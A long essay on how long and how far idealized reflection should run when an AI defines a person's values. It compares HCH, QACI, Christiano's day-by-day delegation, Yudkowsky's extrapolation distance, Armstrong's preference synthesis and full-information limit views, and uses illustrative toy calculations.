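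Leake and Persson's definition doesn't set the length of an interval. It only requires a signed answer somewhere in the future of the question, so the interval lasts as long as the person takes. The number of intervals is also open, because each one determines whether there will be another. The chain of 1,000 one-day intervals is therefore only one way of using QACI, and a strict reflection budget would have to specify both the length and the number of intervals.

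Each interval has to be fairly short, but for a different reason from the one that favors short runs in HCH. The person lives in the ordinary world, where someone else may build a dangerous AI while she is still thinking. This is unlikely to matter if she answers within a day. Every interval starts from the same morning, so a chain can contain a thousand years of thought without the outside world getting past that evening.

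Starting every interval from the same morning protects the person reflecting from the slow effects of isolation and age, but it also repeats any problem she had that morning. If she had a headache, or had spent the week reading one persuasive philosopher, she begins every interval with the same headache or the same influence.

As in Christiano's 2012 proposal, the AI has to estimate the result without computing it. In Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, one character argues that the AI could make reasonable guesses even though the full calculation runs through the entire history of the universe. The scoring calculation ignores all input, so the AI cannot steer its true result.

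### Handing over a day at a time

Christiano returned to the problem in 2021, in the "indirect normativity" part of a report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to reveal what it knows). His 2012 proposal had asked the AI to reason about a hypothetical person with an unlimited computer. In the new version, people live in the real world and their AI protects them while they think. Today's person passes the question of what is good to a slightly later self, who passes it to a later one, and so on. The AI uses the judgment of the person at the end of the chain to evaluate its options now.

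When day-long runs are joined together, the later self remembers the earlier days, so after 1,000 days she has had 1,000 days in which to drift. But each self only has to decide whether to trust the next day's self, and it's easier to judge whether tomorrow's self will be a sound judge than to judge a self a thousand years away. Even so, a person could approve of every handover and still be appalled by the self considering the question after ten years.

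| Arrangement | What passes on | Longest time lived by one mind | Total subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCH: one hour each, ten sub-questions, three levels below the top | Written answers | 1 hour | 1,111 hours |
| HCH: one day each, ten sub-questions, ten levels in all | Written answers | 1 day | About 3 million years |
| QACI: 1,000 one-day intervals | Notes | 1 day | 1,000 days |
| Day-by-day delegation for 1,000 days | The whole person | 1,000 days | 1,000 days |

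One questioner objected that the chain might lead to people in futures the AI considers very improbable, and that an AI has little reason to be good at predicting such people. Christiano answered that he wanted to delegate only to people very similar to those who will actually exist. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that she was helping to define the AI's goal, whereas the person in his earlier proposal knows that she is hypothetical.

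Christiano also pointed out a weakness in his own proposal. When the people in a possible future can't get what they want, the AI is supposed to back up and consider a different future. Suppose someone in the chain becomes wiser and realizes that something in her past was bad. If she reports it, the AI may choose a future in which she never exists, so she has a selfish reason to say that all is well. Christiano didn't think it was clear how to handle this. The problem is awkward for a method of reflection because it discourages people from reporting the late discoveries that reflection was meant to produce.

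### When answers become questions

The claim that an hour is safe is most convincing when a person gets an ordinary question from the outside world, but most people in a tree or chain get their material from other people in the process.

One defender of Christiano's approach sketched an argument by induction, which means showing that something holds at the start and that no later step can break it. The first step is to assume that the questions the outside world would naturally send in are very unlikely to shift a person's values within an hour. The next step adds every question that someone could produce by repeatedly splitting those up. If an uncorrupted person never deliberately turns a harmless question into a harmful one, and voting among many repeated runs removes harmful accidents, then all of these questions are harmless and the values of the people answering them don't drift.

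This seems right for mathematical conjectures or problems in the game of Go, since no Go position corrupts anyone. The defender thought it might also hold for most single pages of ordinary text. A critic doubted even that, because a model of the reader and a fairly crude search for the text that affects him most may be enough to produce a corrupting page. The assumption is safe only if nobody outside has such tools.

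The critic next objected that errors could pass from one run to the next. To do the work of someone who contemplates a question for years, short-lived people have to pass information along, and one of them might pass along a false philosophical epiphany. Voting among copies helps if the epiphany was a fluke, but not if the person is naturally prone to that mistake or his strange situation encourages it, because then most of the copies will make it.

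The system's outputs also influence its later inputs. Someone could submit a series of innocent-looking questions, use the answers to help write a corrupting page, and then submit the page. The defender found all these objections reasonable and thought this one was the biggest problem for the structure of the argument. To restore the induction, one would have to either block all information from flowing from one use of the system to the next or argue that the part of civilization it flows through is also safe.

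But the danger from repeated use matters less for a reflection budget than for an assistant that answers questions all day, because people could ask the system once what to value and then stop. The false epiphany matters more, because the question is philosophical from the start. The critic thought that a rigorous argument for safety would need a deep understanding of what makes philosophical reasoning go well, which nobody has, and that coherent extrapolated volition faces much the same problem.

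A little arithmetic separates the two sides. Let ε be the chance that a person goes wrong unprompted during her hour, and let q be the chance that one corrupted answer corrupts the person who reads it. If everyone above the bottom level reads ten answers, the risk for a person with k levels below her is, while it remains small, about

p(k) = ε + 10q × p(k − 1), with p(0) = ε.

Let ε be one in 10,000. If q is 5%, the top person's risk of corruption never exceeds two in 10,000, however deep the tree is. If q is 50%, each new level multiplies the risk by about five, so it is about 1.5% with three levels below her, and corruption is almost certain with nine. The threshold between these two cases is q = 10%, which is one divided by the number of answers each person reads.

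A chain is less risky because each person reads only one set of notes. If corruption passes on half the time (q = 50%), each person's risk of being corrupted stays below two in 10,000, however long the chain is. If it always passes on, the risk reaches about 9.5% after 1,000 intervals.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the two sides disagreed about. People seldom change their values in an hour, which is evidence that ε is small. The worry about false epiphanies concerns q, and shorter runs may make q larger because a person with an hour has little time to examine a suspicious answer. People could lower q by distrusting what their helpers send them, but Christiano thought that being more guarded would make the system less capable, even if it became more likely to reflect their interests.

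### What the notes leave out

Reading time, more than storage, probably limits what one person can pass to the next. One account of QACI allows a gigabyte for each message, enough for about 170 million words. At 250 words a minute and ten hours a day, reading that much would take about three years. A person with a one-day interval who spends three hours reading can take in about 45,000 words, roughly a short book. She has to rediscover or do without anything her predecessors learned that is not in those words.

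The research organization Ought tested handovers with a relay of programmers. Each worked on a puzzle they hadn't seen before for a few minutes, then left notes for the next. Comparing a relay with one programmer who has the same total time would measure how much the handovers hurt performance. But programming puzzles have answers that anyone can check, and a relay that solves them very well could still fail to convey how compelling a moral consideration is.

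The earlier example of the drug that removes grief shows how much this could matter. A woman who thinks without interruption turns against the drug at around step 110, when the slow argument against it outweighs the fast one in its favor. Suppose instead that she thinks in intervals of 50 steps. Each new self quickly grasps the fast argument again, but the notes preserve only a fraction r of her predecessor's grasp of the slow one. Her grasp of the slow argument at the end of an interval then approaches

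s = (1 − e^(−0.5)) / (1 − r × e^(−0.5)),

where 1 would be a complete grasp. She turns against the drug only if s exceeds about 0.66, which requires r to be above roughly 67%. If the notes preserve 80%, she changes her mind in the third interval, a little later than she would have alone. If they preserve 50%, s levels off at about 0.56 and she favors the drug forever. A million intervals give the same verdict as ten.

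Doubling each interval to 100 steps has a far larger effect, because the notes then need to preserve only about 14% of her grasp. In this example, the answer depends much more on how long each person thinks than on how many people think.

Lossy notes can filter out corrupting ideas too, which is why a lower q reduces the risk in the previous calculation. But notes may not lose good and bad ideas at the same rate. A false epiphany that fits on one page may survive many more handovers than a sound argument that takes a week to feel. Short runs work best for reasoning that each reader can check line by line, such as a proof, because the notes can carry all of it and the reader has some way to reject a bad step. The case for short runs depends heavily on how much of a person's reflection on her own values has that form, which is uncertain.

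## The case for stopping close to the present person

Short runs seem safe because a person's values change little in an hour. A more direct approach would limit how far the values can change and let reflection take as long as it needs within that limit. On this view, what a person wants is what some improved version of them would choose, provided the present person could still follow how that version reached the choice.

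Time is only a rough proxy for how far reflection moves someone from their present self. Fred learns in a second that the diamond is in box B, and he changes his choice without becoming a different sort of person. A mathematician can work on a conjecture for forty years and keep the same attitudes to her friends and her country. The page of corrupting text that worried the critic of HCH could change someone's basic values in less than an hour. A one-hour limit would interrupt the mathematician for no good reason and fail to prevent that change in values. A limit on how far the person moves would avoid both problems.

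### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky called his rough measure of this movement "distance". It depends on how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and on how firm the steps leading to it were. Her actual decision is at distance zero. At short distance, she would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, she would need extended education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects he might find the wishes of "galaxy Joe", a vastly enhanced version of himself, incomprehensible in this way. A wish that outrages her is probably at less than long distance, since she has to understand it to be outraged.

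Box B is at short distance from Fred. For medium distance, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Someone who could look inside Fred's mind would see that he hates Steve and made up this reason. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to grow into someone who doesn't hate. In the extrapolation, this hope gets stronger over the years, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

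He then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what Fred would want a safe AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to have a view, and the present Fred might not recognize the man he became. Chance events along the way would also produce different Freds, who would probably write different AIs. This second difficulty is spread, the unpredictability of the extrapolated wish. Muddle is inconsistency, as when a man wouldn't want a banana if he got one tomorrow but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one.

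Distance, spread and muddle can vary separately. Tomorrow's wish for a banana is close to the present person but may be unpredictable. Extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person adds distance but can reduce spread. For example, a man who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. A limit on distance alone would therefore let through wishes that are close but almost random. Yudkowsky wanted the young AI to leave the question pending when spread and muddle get too high, and to call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

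### Warnings and commands

Yudkowsky's scheme allows extrapolation to continue with no fixed cutoff, but its results gradually lose influence as they get further from the present person. Instructions to do something lose influence much faster than instructions to stop.

He imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't comprehend. He thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to prevent anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

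Yudkowsky gives no formula, but a simple one illustrates the idea. Let p be the probability that the distant selves have the wish, and d their distance in some unit. Let a command have force p × e^(−d/5) and a warning have force p × e^(−d/50), and let the AI act on anything with a force above 0.3. With p at 80%, the AI stops acting on commands at a distance of about 5 and on warnings at about 49. At a distance of 20, a warning has a force of 0.54 and a command only 0.015, so the AI acts on the warning but not the command.

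The asymmetry makes sense because one kind of mistake usually does less harm than the other. If the distant selves are wrong about cheesecake, protecting it wastes a little effort and leaves every option open. Reorganizing everyone's life around it would do far more harm and might be hard to undo.

Obeying some warnings would do great harm, however. Suppose the distant selves object, for equally incomprehensible reasons, to any cure for aging. Their wish is a "don't", but if the AI obeys it, people will go on dying of old age. Yudkowsky partly answers this by tying the amount of agreement a wish needs to how much of the future it affects. It takes little agreement to rule out a narrow slice of possible futures, but a lot to steer humanity into one. A ban on curing aging rules out a very wide slice, so it should need strong support. But then whether a wish is phrased as a "don't" matters less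 than how much harm would come from following it by mistake.

Yudkowsky introduced the three measures as ad hoc and expected more elegant principles to replace them. Later in the same paper, he decided that he had been confusing the first procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a pleasant world for people to live in afterward. He moved the rules about influence out of the procedure and into that later world, and would allow them back only if they didn't make the procedure too hard to change. He worried that if every change required a compromise, it would be almost impossible to abolish the rule requiring compromise, and humanity might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He wanted humanity to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely if it agreed strongly enough.

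His paper is therefore stronger evidence that the asymmetry is attractive than that anyone has worked out how to implement it. His rule for adjusting how far to extrapolate still keeps the idea, since it also requires that medium-distance wishes not conflict with "long-distance vetoes".

### Asking the nearer self about the farther one

To decide whether to extrapolate beyond medium distance, Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He then tries to follow that advice himself. He expects that each side would tell the other to extrapolate at least to medium distance, hoping that this would remove the other's errors. He thinks they would all let their medium-distance volitions decide whether to go further. He could imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible will only if there were a reason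 he could understand.

This proposal has an advantage over a number chosen in advance, because a medium-distance self knows more than the present person about what further reflection involves and can still explain her decision, given time. Yudkowsky describes a similar procedure for defining wisdom. One asks what definition a person would choose if she knew more and thought faster, then what definition that wiser self would choose, while tracking the growing distance from the original person. But if the medium-distance self decides to continue, the limit has only delayed further reflection, and if she is already slightly corrupted, her permission is less reliable than it seems.

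Limiting the size of each step also differs from limiting the total change. *Integral versus differential ethics* illustrates this with a puzzle about population. Most people accept that adding happy lives is good and that sharing happiness more fairly isn't bad. But repeating these two steps many times leads to the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. *Integral vs differential ethics, continued* extends the puzzle to a world with trillions of people in agony and enough happy people to outweigh them. Someone reasoning differentially accepts the conclusion because each step seemed sound, while someone reasoning integrally looks at where the steps lead and concludes that at least one of them was wrong.

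The same choice arises for a person's values. Suppose a woman answers 1,000 moral questions, each step of reflection changes a random 1% of her answers, and no answer ever returns to the original. Each self agrees with the next on 99% of the questions, so a rule that requires only her approval of each step could allow 100 steps, after which only about 366 of her original answers would remain. A rule that requires her to keep 80% of her original answers would end reflection after 22 steps. Only the second rule keeps her close to where she started, whether or not the changes are improvements.

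### Why the present person might have more say

One reason to stay close to the present person is that extrapolation becomes unreliable as it moves further away. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict one another badly and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. But Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a powerful genie. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and granting a wish that would kill him, even if the genie has explained why it would and Fred insists. This reason for staying close gets weaker as the extrapolator gets better.

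Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason for stopping early that would still apply if prediction improved. In an online discussion of indirect normativity, he argued that we agree much more strongly with the values of our current selves than with those of possible simulated future selves, and that we understand the pressures on us now better than those they would face. He concluded that people should try to solve the problems of value early and leave technical problems to their simulated successors. When someone replied that the successors could also look for failures, for instance by isolating part of the process and studying it from outside, Armstrong answered that they might notice a problem only after they had already altered themselves.

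*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* explains how this could happen. If a person stops at reflective equilibrium, she judges her final morality only by its own standards, not by her original values. Suppose she is trying to reconcile her belief in preserving human cultures with her belief in individual freedom. The balance is hard to find, and if she drops either belief at any point, the problem becomes much easier. Once she has dropped it, she is unlikely to take it up again. Such an error can therefore end reflection early and feel like success. One remedy the post lists is to avoid moving too far from the starting point, so that she can still notice the value she dropped.

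Armstrong's own alternative stays very close to the present person. In the research agenda discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he tries to combine a person's preferences at about the present moment into a utility function. The AI may use preferences she has never expressed only if she would reveal them in answer to a short hypothetical question, such as whether she would want sushi if she walked past a certain restaurant. Her answers to long hypotheticals don't count, because a long description might sway her. The wishes she would have after becoming much wiser don't count either, except to the extent that she now wants them to. He would correct preferences that rest on false beliefs, such as the belief that trees can think. But he accepts that if the person is bigoted or selfish, the utility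 function will be too.

The fact that we agree most with our present values is a weak argument for stopping close to them, because people in every period could say the same about theirs. On the constitutive reading, a defender can at least add that only a person's own attitudes could make something good for her, and that her present attitudes are hers in a way that a remote successor's may not be. On the evidential reading, her agreement with herself is little evidence that she is right. Armstrong's point about pressures is stronger there, since it gives a reason to expect distant selves to make mistakes.

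### The view from 1800

Yudkowsky's paper also contains a strong case for extrapolating far from the present person. While discussing whether the programmers should look at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acts on it, he asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended, but others would have been horrified that federal law had forced the opinion of a few on every state. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this.

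The abolitionists already wanted to end slavery, but acceptance of interracial marriage was much further from their views. A rule that let them judge all the changes together by the final result might have led them to reject even the end of slavery. Practices we now take for granted might look as bad to our successors. Yudkowsky's candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

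The asymmetry between warnings and commands helps less against widespread wrongs. Warnings can generally come from more distant selves than commands can, but by Yudkowsky's criterion, a warning that rules out a large share of the likely near futures needs more agreement and must come from closer selves. "Stop keeping slaves" is such a warning in a society where slavery is widespread, because most of that society's likely near futures include slavery. The scheme would therefore work less well the more common a wrong is.

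In *Future-proof ethics*, Karnofsky makes the general case against relying on present opinion. He thinks ethics based on common sense has a horrible track record, and he quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's list of things people once approved of, such as beating one's wife and children and hanging people for homosexuality. A reader objected that a conservative Christian from hundreds of years ago might look at today's society and see only sin. Even if values had merely shifted without improving, the people living afterward would still call the change progress.

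This objection weakens the historical argument but doesn't defeat it. Some of the change since 1800 happened for reasons that people could have checked at the time. Claims about racial inferiority were false, and slavery conflicted with the principles of liberty that many slaveholders professed. An extrapolation that used those reasons would start from the slaveholder's own beliefs. Even Armstrong's agenda might move some way toward abolition like this, since it includes people's present wishes to be more generous or more consistent. It would probably get less far with a slaveholder without those wishes.

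Yudkowsky thinks something about a good distant future is guaranteed to horrify us, because things would have gotten better. He may be overconfident, but if he is right, horror is nearly useless as a signal to stop. A present person would recoil from both a good future and a corrupted one, so no one could tell from her reaction which one she was seeing.

### Measuring distance

Counting changed judgments, as in the example of the 1,000 questions, treats every question alike. By that measure, a man in 1800 who changed his mind about fifty dishes would have moved fifty times as far as one who turned against slavery. The questions therefore need weights. If the man himself chooses them, the questions he cares about most will get the largest weights, so correcting his mistakes on those questions will count as moving the farthest. If the designers choose them, the measure will depend on the designers'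 view of what matters, even though counting seemed to avoid deciding which changes are improvements.

A reader of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* suggested a different neutral rule: resolving an inconsistency must never make a morality simpler. This would stop the woman from settling her dilemma by dropping either cultures or freedom. But another reader considered someone who has one set of moral rules for people of one race and another for everyone else. The rule would forbid him to give up the distinction, because doing so would make his morality simpler. The discussion also raised the honoring of ancestors, which many Westerners have largely abandoned even though it is fairly consistent with their other values. Honoring ancestors takes effort, and they can't object when it stops. We can measure how far this change moved people from their earlier values, but that distance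 doesn't show whether they lost something or outgrew it.

A defender can reply that the limit serves as insurance, so distance doesn't have to separate good changes from bad ones. An AI that acts only on wishes close to people's present ones will miss some moral progress, but living people can still make that progress later, as they did between 1800 and 2000. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he guessed that humanity would want only emergency first aid from the AI and would make its other decisions itself. If an AI had prevented epidemics in 1800 and done little else, its ignorance about interracial marriage would have done limited harm.

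This seems to me the best defense of the view, but it depends on leaving people free to change. An AI that permanently enforced the values of 1800 would turn a cautious limit into a disaster. Armstrong's version is more exposed to this danger because he wants a utility function partly for its stability. He acknowledges that preserving moral growth would be hard. We could program people's values to become less selfish over time, but he thinks that feels like a cheat, since we would already know what those values would become.

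### Who explains, and for how long

Yudkowsky grades distance by whether the person would agree if someone explained the wish to her, which avoids counting judgments. Her answer may depend on what is familiar to her. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would see Fred's regret about wanting to kill Steve as similar to his regret about box A, and would call it a short-distance extrapolation. A change in the surrounding culture would then have shortened the distance without changing the wish.

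The outcome also depends on the teacher. Suppose a teacher takes the woman considering the grief-removing drug through the same thoughts as before, at the same speed. After 80 steps, her support for the drug is still +0.17, so she hasn't accepted the wish to refuse it. If a gifted teacher chooses better cases and the slow argument against the drug sinks in twice as fast, she turns against the drug at step 55 instead of 110, and her support after 80 steps is −0.20. If a teacher never mentioned the slow argument, she could listen for years without changing her mind.

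An unscrupulous teacher creates the opposite problem, because a person might come to agree with almost anything if the explanation is long and clever enough. Armstrong faces this problem with people who want to adopt any view they hear a convincing argument for. If the AI honors that wish without restriction, his ban on long hypotheticals has no effect. He would accept such wishes only where a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, can satisfy them. This limit protects the person from an unscrupulous teacher, but it also excludes the honest teacher who needs 200 steps.

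A designer could choose a standard teacher and a standard length of time. With the gifted teacher, the woman considering the drug could come to want to refuse it under a limit of 60 steps but not under a limit of 50. The designer would then have to defend the chosen limit, which is a reflection budget for the explanation.

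## The case for no budget at all

Whoever sets the length of the teacher's explanation in effect chooses whether the woman wants the grief-removing drug. The limit view avoids this choice by setting no length. On this view, what is good for her is whatever she would settle on if she could reflect for as long as it might still change her mind.

The main argument for having no budget is that any finite budget can leave out a thought that would have changed the person's verdict. When the woman thinks without a teacher, a budget of 109 steps gives her a verdict that she would disown after one more step, and a defender of that budget has to tell her that the step doesn't count. A larger budget has the same problem because, as Carlsmith points out, one can imagine a more exhaustive process for any fixed number of thinkers and years. Her verdict at the limit avoids this objection because no later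 version of her disagrees with it.

Carlsmith is critical of the view overall but has some sympathy for another argument in its favor. If there are no independent facts about value, a person with full information has already learned everything she can from the world, so she has no reason to delay a decision in case she learns something new. Neither a year nor a million years of reflection would be as natural a stopping point.

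### From the end of inquiry to full information

The view comes from Peirce's theory of truth. *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (Peirce, 1878) defined the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". One of its examples was the speed of light, which one investigator might study through the transits of Venus, another through the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others by laboratory methods. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each investigator improves his method.

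Peirce set no deadline for inquiry. He asked how anyone could say that some question would never be solved if science went on "for a million, or a billion, or any number of years you please". He also thought it made no difference when people actually stop. He allowed that human perversity might lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts, but that would not make it true, because another species able and inclined to investigate would eventually reach the opinion that humans had missed. A defender of the limit view can say much the same about a person who dies before she finishes thinking.

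The idea has less support when applied to value than to truth. Peirce thought that "a force outside of themselves" carries investigators to the same conclusion, whatever they believed at the start. When investigators measure the speed of light, for example, the actual speed affects their results. On the evidential reading, facts about value might play a similar part. On the constitutive reading there are no such facts, so there is less reason to expect one person's reflection to settle, or two people's to settle on the same thing. A definition of one person's good can allow for disagreement between people, since different things may be good for different people, but it requires each person's own reflection to settle.

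Roderick Firth's ideal observer needs no time to gather facts, because he already knows every nonmoral fact. In 1952, Firth analyzed a moral statement as a claim about how any such observer would react. The observer is also "omnipercipient", which roughly means that he can picture all of those facts vividly, and he is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise normal. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would have made the analysis circular. He concluded, in a line that Ben-Moshe quotes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God."

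Full-information accounts apply the same idea to a person's own good. Richard Brandt's 1979 version required only the information available to the person. Don Loeb, whose views the forum post *Against utilitarianism* reviews, objected that restricting the information to the science of a person's day would make her good depend implausibly on when she lived. Suppose a woman would give up a way of life if she knew it slowly damaged her memory, and scientists discover the damage in 1950. Under the restriction, that life could be good for her in 1949 and bad for her in 1951, although its effects are the same.

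Peter Railton dropped the restriction. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. A fully informed self might long to work on a mathematical problem that the ordinary person couldn't understand. So Railton asks what the informed self would want the ordinary person to want in his present situation, which probably isn't to work on that problem.

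Peirce's process never has to stop, while Firth's observer and Railton's adviser start with all the relevant information. The two approaches give the same answer if endless reflection eventually gathers that information, but it might not. Carlsmith notes that some people might happily lock in their values early and remain ignorant forever. If a woman decides at step 20 never to read another book or hear another argument, her values have settled, but a fully informed version of her may disagree with them. To rule this out, a defender of the limit view has to require her to keep learning, even if she would rather not.

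### What it means to settle

V(b), the answer under budget b, has a limit if there is some budget B beyond which it never changes again:

V(b) = V(B) for every b ≥ B.

The limit is then V(B). In the original drug example, the smallest such B is 110 steps. In the version with a third, very slow argument, the woman changes her mind twice and the smallest B is about 690 steps. The definition allows any finite number of reversals, however late the last one comes. If she reverses her verdict forever, V(b) has no limit, so the limit view gives no answer for her.

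The definition concerns her verdict, which can settle even though her feelings continue to shift. In the original example, her net support for the drug keeps falling very slightly forever, even after her verdict is final. The definition has to be looser for answers that come in degrees, such as the share of her income she should give away. For these answers, given any margin, however small, there must be a budget beyond which the answer stays within that margin of the limit.

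If someone chooses a million-year budget because she expects reflection to settle much sooner, and she is right, the budget and the limit view give the same answer. If the last reversal instead comes in year 1,200,000, the earlier answer stands under the budget but is mistaken on the limit view, even if nobody ever finds out.

### Settling without knowing it

In 1965, Gold and Putnam published papers in the same issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* about procedures that settle in this sense. An ordinary decision procedure stops after a finite time and gives the right answer. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed this requirement in two ways. The machine may change its answer any finite number of times, as long as the last one is right, and nobody needs to be able to tell whether it has finished changing it.

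Machines of this kind can answer whether a given program will ever finish, which no ordinary procedure can do in general. One such machine first prints "no", then runs the program one step at a time, and prints "yes" if the program finishes. It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always correct.

Suppose the machine is given a program that checks the even numbers one by one for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program finishes only if it finds an exception. If the conjecture is true, the machine's "no" is correct from the start and will never change, but watching the machine will never prove that this answer is correct. In Putnam's words, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

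The machine settles on every program after some definite number of steps, but no general method can calculate a budget that is always large enough. Suppose a method gave, for every program, a number of steps B after which the machine's answer was final, even if B was far larger than necessary. Then calculating B, running the machine on the program for B steps and reading off the answer would be an ordinary procedure for determining whether any program finishes, and no such procedure exists.

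Putnam also showed that these machines can answer exactly the questions that an ordinary computer could answer if it had a device that correctly determines whether any given program will finish. *On the arithmetical complexity of models* (2025) gives the modern statement of this result, the Limit Lemma, and credits it to Joseph Shoenfield. One of Christiano's commenters wanted to build such a device into the simulated person's computer. In principle, the simulated person could get the same answers without the device by letting an ordinary computer revise its guesses forever, but she would not generally know when an answer was final.

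Knowing the maximum number of times she might change her mind would help a little. Putnam considered machines that change their answer at most k times, for some fixed k. If k is three, she can stop with certainty after her third reversal, but not after her second, because the third could come at any later time, or never.

None of this counts against the limit view as a definition. A limit can determine what is good for a person even if nobody can identify it with certainty, just as Christiano's AI was supposed to aim at a number that it could only estimate. The theorem also concerns all programs at once, so one particular person's reflection may still be easy to predict, and an AI could reasonably be 99% confident that she won't change her mind again.

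The theorem also requires that the mind's memory can grow. A deterministic mind with fixed memory and no outside input has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat one and then loop forever. With 10^15 bits of memory, it enters the loop within 2^(10^15) steps, and running it for that many more steps shows whether its verdict still changes. This budget is guaranteed to be enough, but the number of steps has about 300 trillion digits. The guarantee would also no longer hold if the mind needed a growing memory, as full information would probably require.

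The practical problem is that an AI has to act before anyone can certify which answer is final. Putnam observed that someone who always accepts the machine's latest answer will make only finitely many mistakes. That is acceptable for a mathematician, but an AI that reshapes the world based on the first answer might not be able to use the second.

### Whether one mind could hold it all

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. To determine which of two lives would be better for a person, her fully informed self apparently has to know what each is like from the inside, since some experiences may teach things that no description can.

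*Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the next part of the argument as a choice between two ways of getting this knowledge. In one, a "serial" agent lives one life after another and remembers them all. Suppose the woman first lives as a surgeon who works in a dozen countries, and then as a farmer who never leaves the village where she was born. A farmer like that may be content partly because she has known nothing else. If the woman remembers being a surgeon, she can't be content in that way, so she doesn't really live the farmer's life and can't report on it.

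An "amnesia" agent forgets each life before she starts the next. She can live as the farmer does, but she assesses each life from within it, and her assessments may conflict. Something has to combine them into one verdict, and it isn't clear what could do so fairly without holding all the lives in mind at once.

Connie Rosati (1995) also doubted that full information is coherent, because some points of view may not fit together in one mind. To appreciate a nun's life, for instance, a woman might need a faith that would prevent her from appreciating a skeptic's. Rosati also thought that a person's good must be able to matter to her as she is, and her fully informed self might be so different that its wishes could not. Beaulieu replied in a 1997 thesis that a mind with enough memory could appreciate differing viewpoints and that people should welcome the changes that more information makes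 to their desires.

A reader of *Against utilitarianism* thought the objection must be wrong, because people compare lives easily. If Alice and Bob each live for one day, and Alice spends hers reading a good book while angry baboons beat Bob up for all of his, Alice has the better life. Another participant replied that it is just as easy to see that a program containing only the instruction "halt" will finish, but this doesn't solve the general problem of which programs finish. That reply is fair, but a full-information account may not need to rank every pair of possible lives. It could still be useful if it ranked most of the lives a person might actually lead.

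Other replies lower the standard for the ideal judge. Stephen Campbell's 2006 thesis compares lives in pairs and accepts a rough ranking, like the ones people make of ice cream flavors. Also in 2006, Anton Tupa thought the judge could assess a life from facts about it without taking up the point of view of the person living it. *Against utilitarianism* rejects the premise that an ideal judge must never err, on the grounds that any moral system will sometimes get things wrong.

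Allowing for error works well on the evidential reading, where even an excellent judge can be mistaken, but it is harder to make sense of on the constitutive reading, where the ideal self has nothing to be mistaken about. Another suggestion from the same discussion fits the constitutive reading better. If some well-informed versions of a person prefer the farmer's life and others prefer the surgeon's, neither life is better for her. This means giving up a complete ranking of lives, but it isn't obvious that we should have expected one.

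### Galaxy Joe

A mind that could remember every possible life would be a strange adviser. Carlsmith imagines galaxy Joe with an optimally designed brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of tiny mirror-like machines with light bouncing between them in enormously complicated patterns, which carry out a computation for which ordinary Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe suggests that it is something like happiness, but admits that the short answer to whether it's conscious is probably no. Ordinary Joe is more drawn to a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing it would be a terrible mistake.

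Ordinary Joe knows he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him, but a brainwashed person also agrees with the result of his brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too may see it as a trap, but after reading it she would see it as an insight. Full information seems to require reading the novel, and reflecting for longer afterward wouldn't tell her which of her two opinions was right.

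A defender of the limit view can reply that nobody should expect to understand a being who knows so much more. Americans in 1800 would have found some of our values bizarre, but that doesn't make them wrong. Galaxy Joe also doesn't have to be the same person as Joe. Carlsmith allows that some psychological continuity between them might be enough.

Continuity alone can't explain galaxy Joe's authority, though. A dog's mind could also be enlarged by degrees until it had full information, but it would be odd for an owner deciding whether to euthanize Fido to defer to that enlarged mind. Perhaps people differ because they already want to learn more and correct their own values. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes galaxy Joe's authority depend on the kinds of correction Joe now wants. If Joe wants to correct his values only in ways he can follow, he has a reason to stop far short of the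 limit.

Ben-Moshe similarly worries that Firth's observer is so far from human sensibilities that it is unclear how anyone could know his reactions or why they should bind anyone. Ben-Moshe prefers a more modest observer based on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined judge whom people construct from their experience of judging one another, by correcting for misinformation and self-interest. People can take up such a standpoint. But a spectator who doesn't know everything might change his mind if he learned more, and the limit view was meant to remove that weakness.

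### The order of learning

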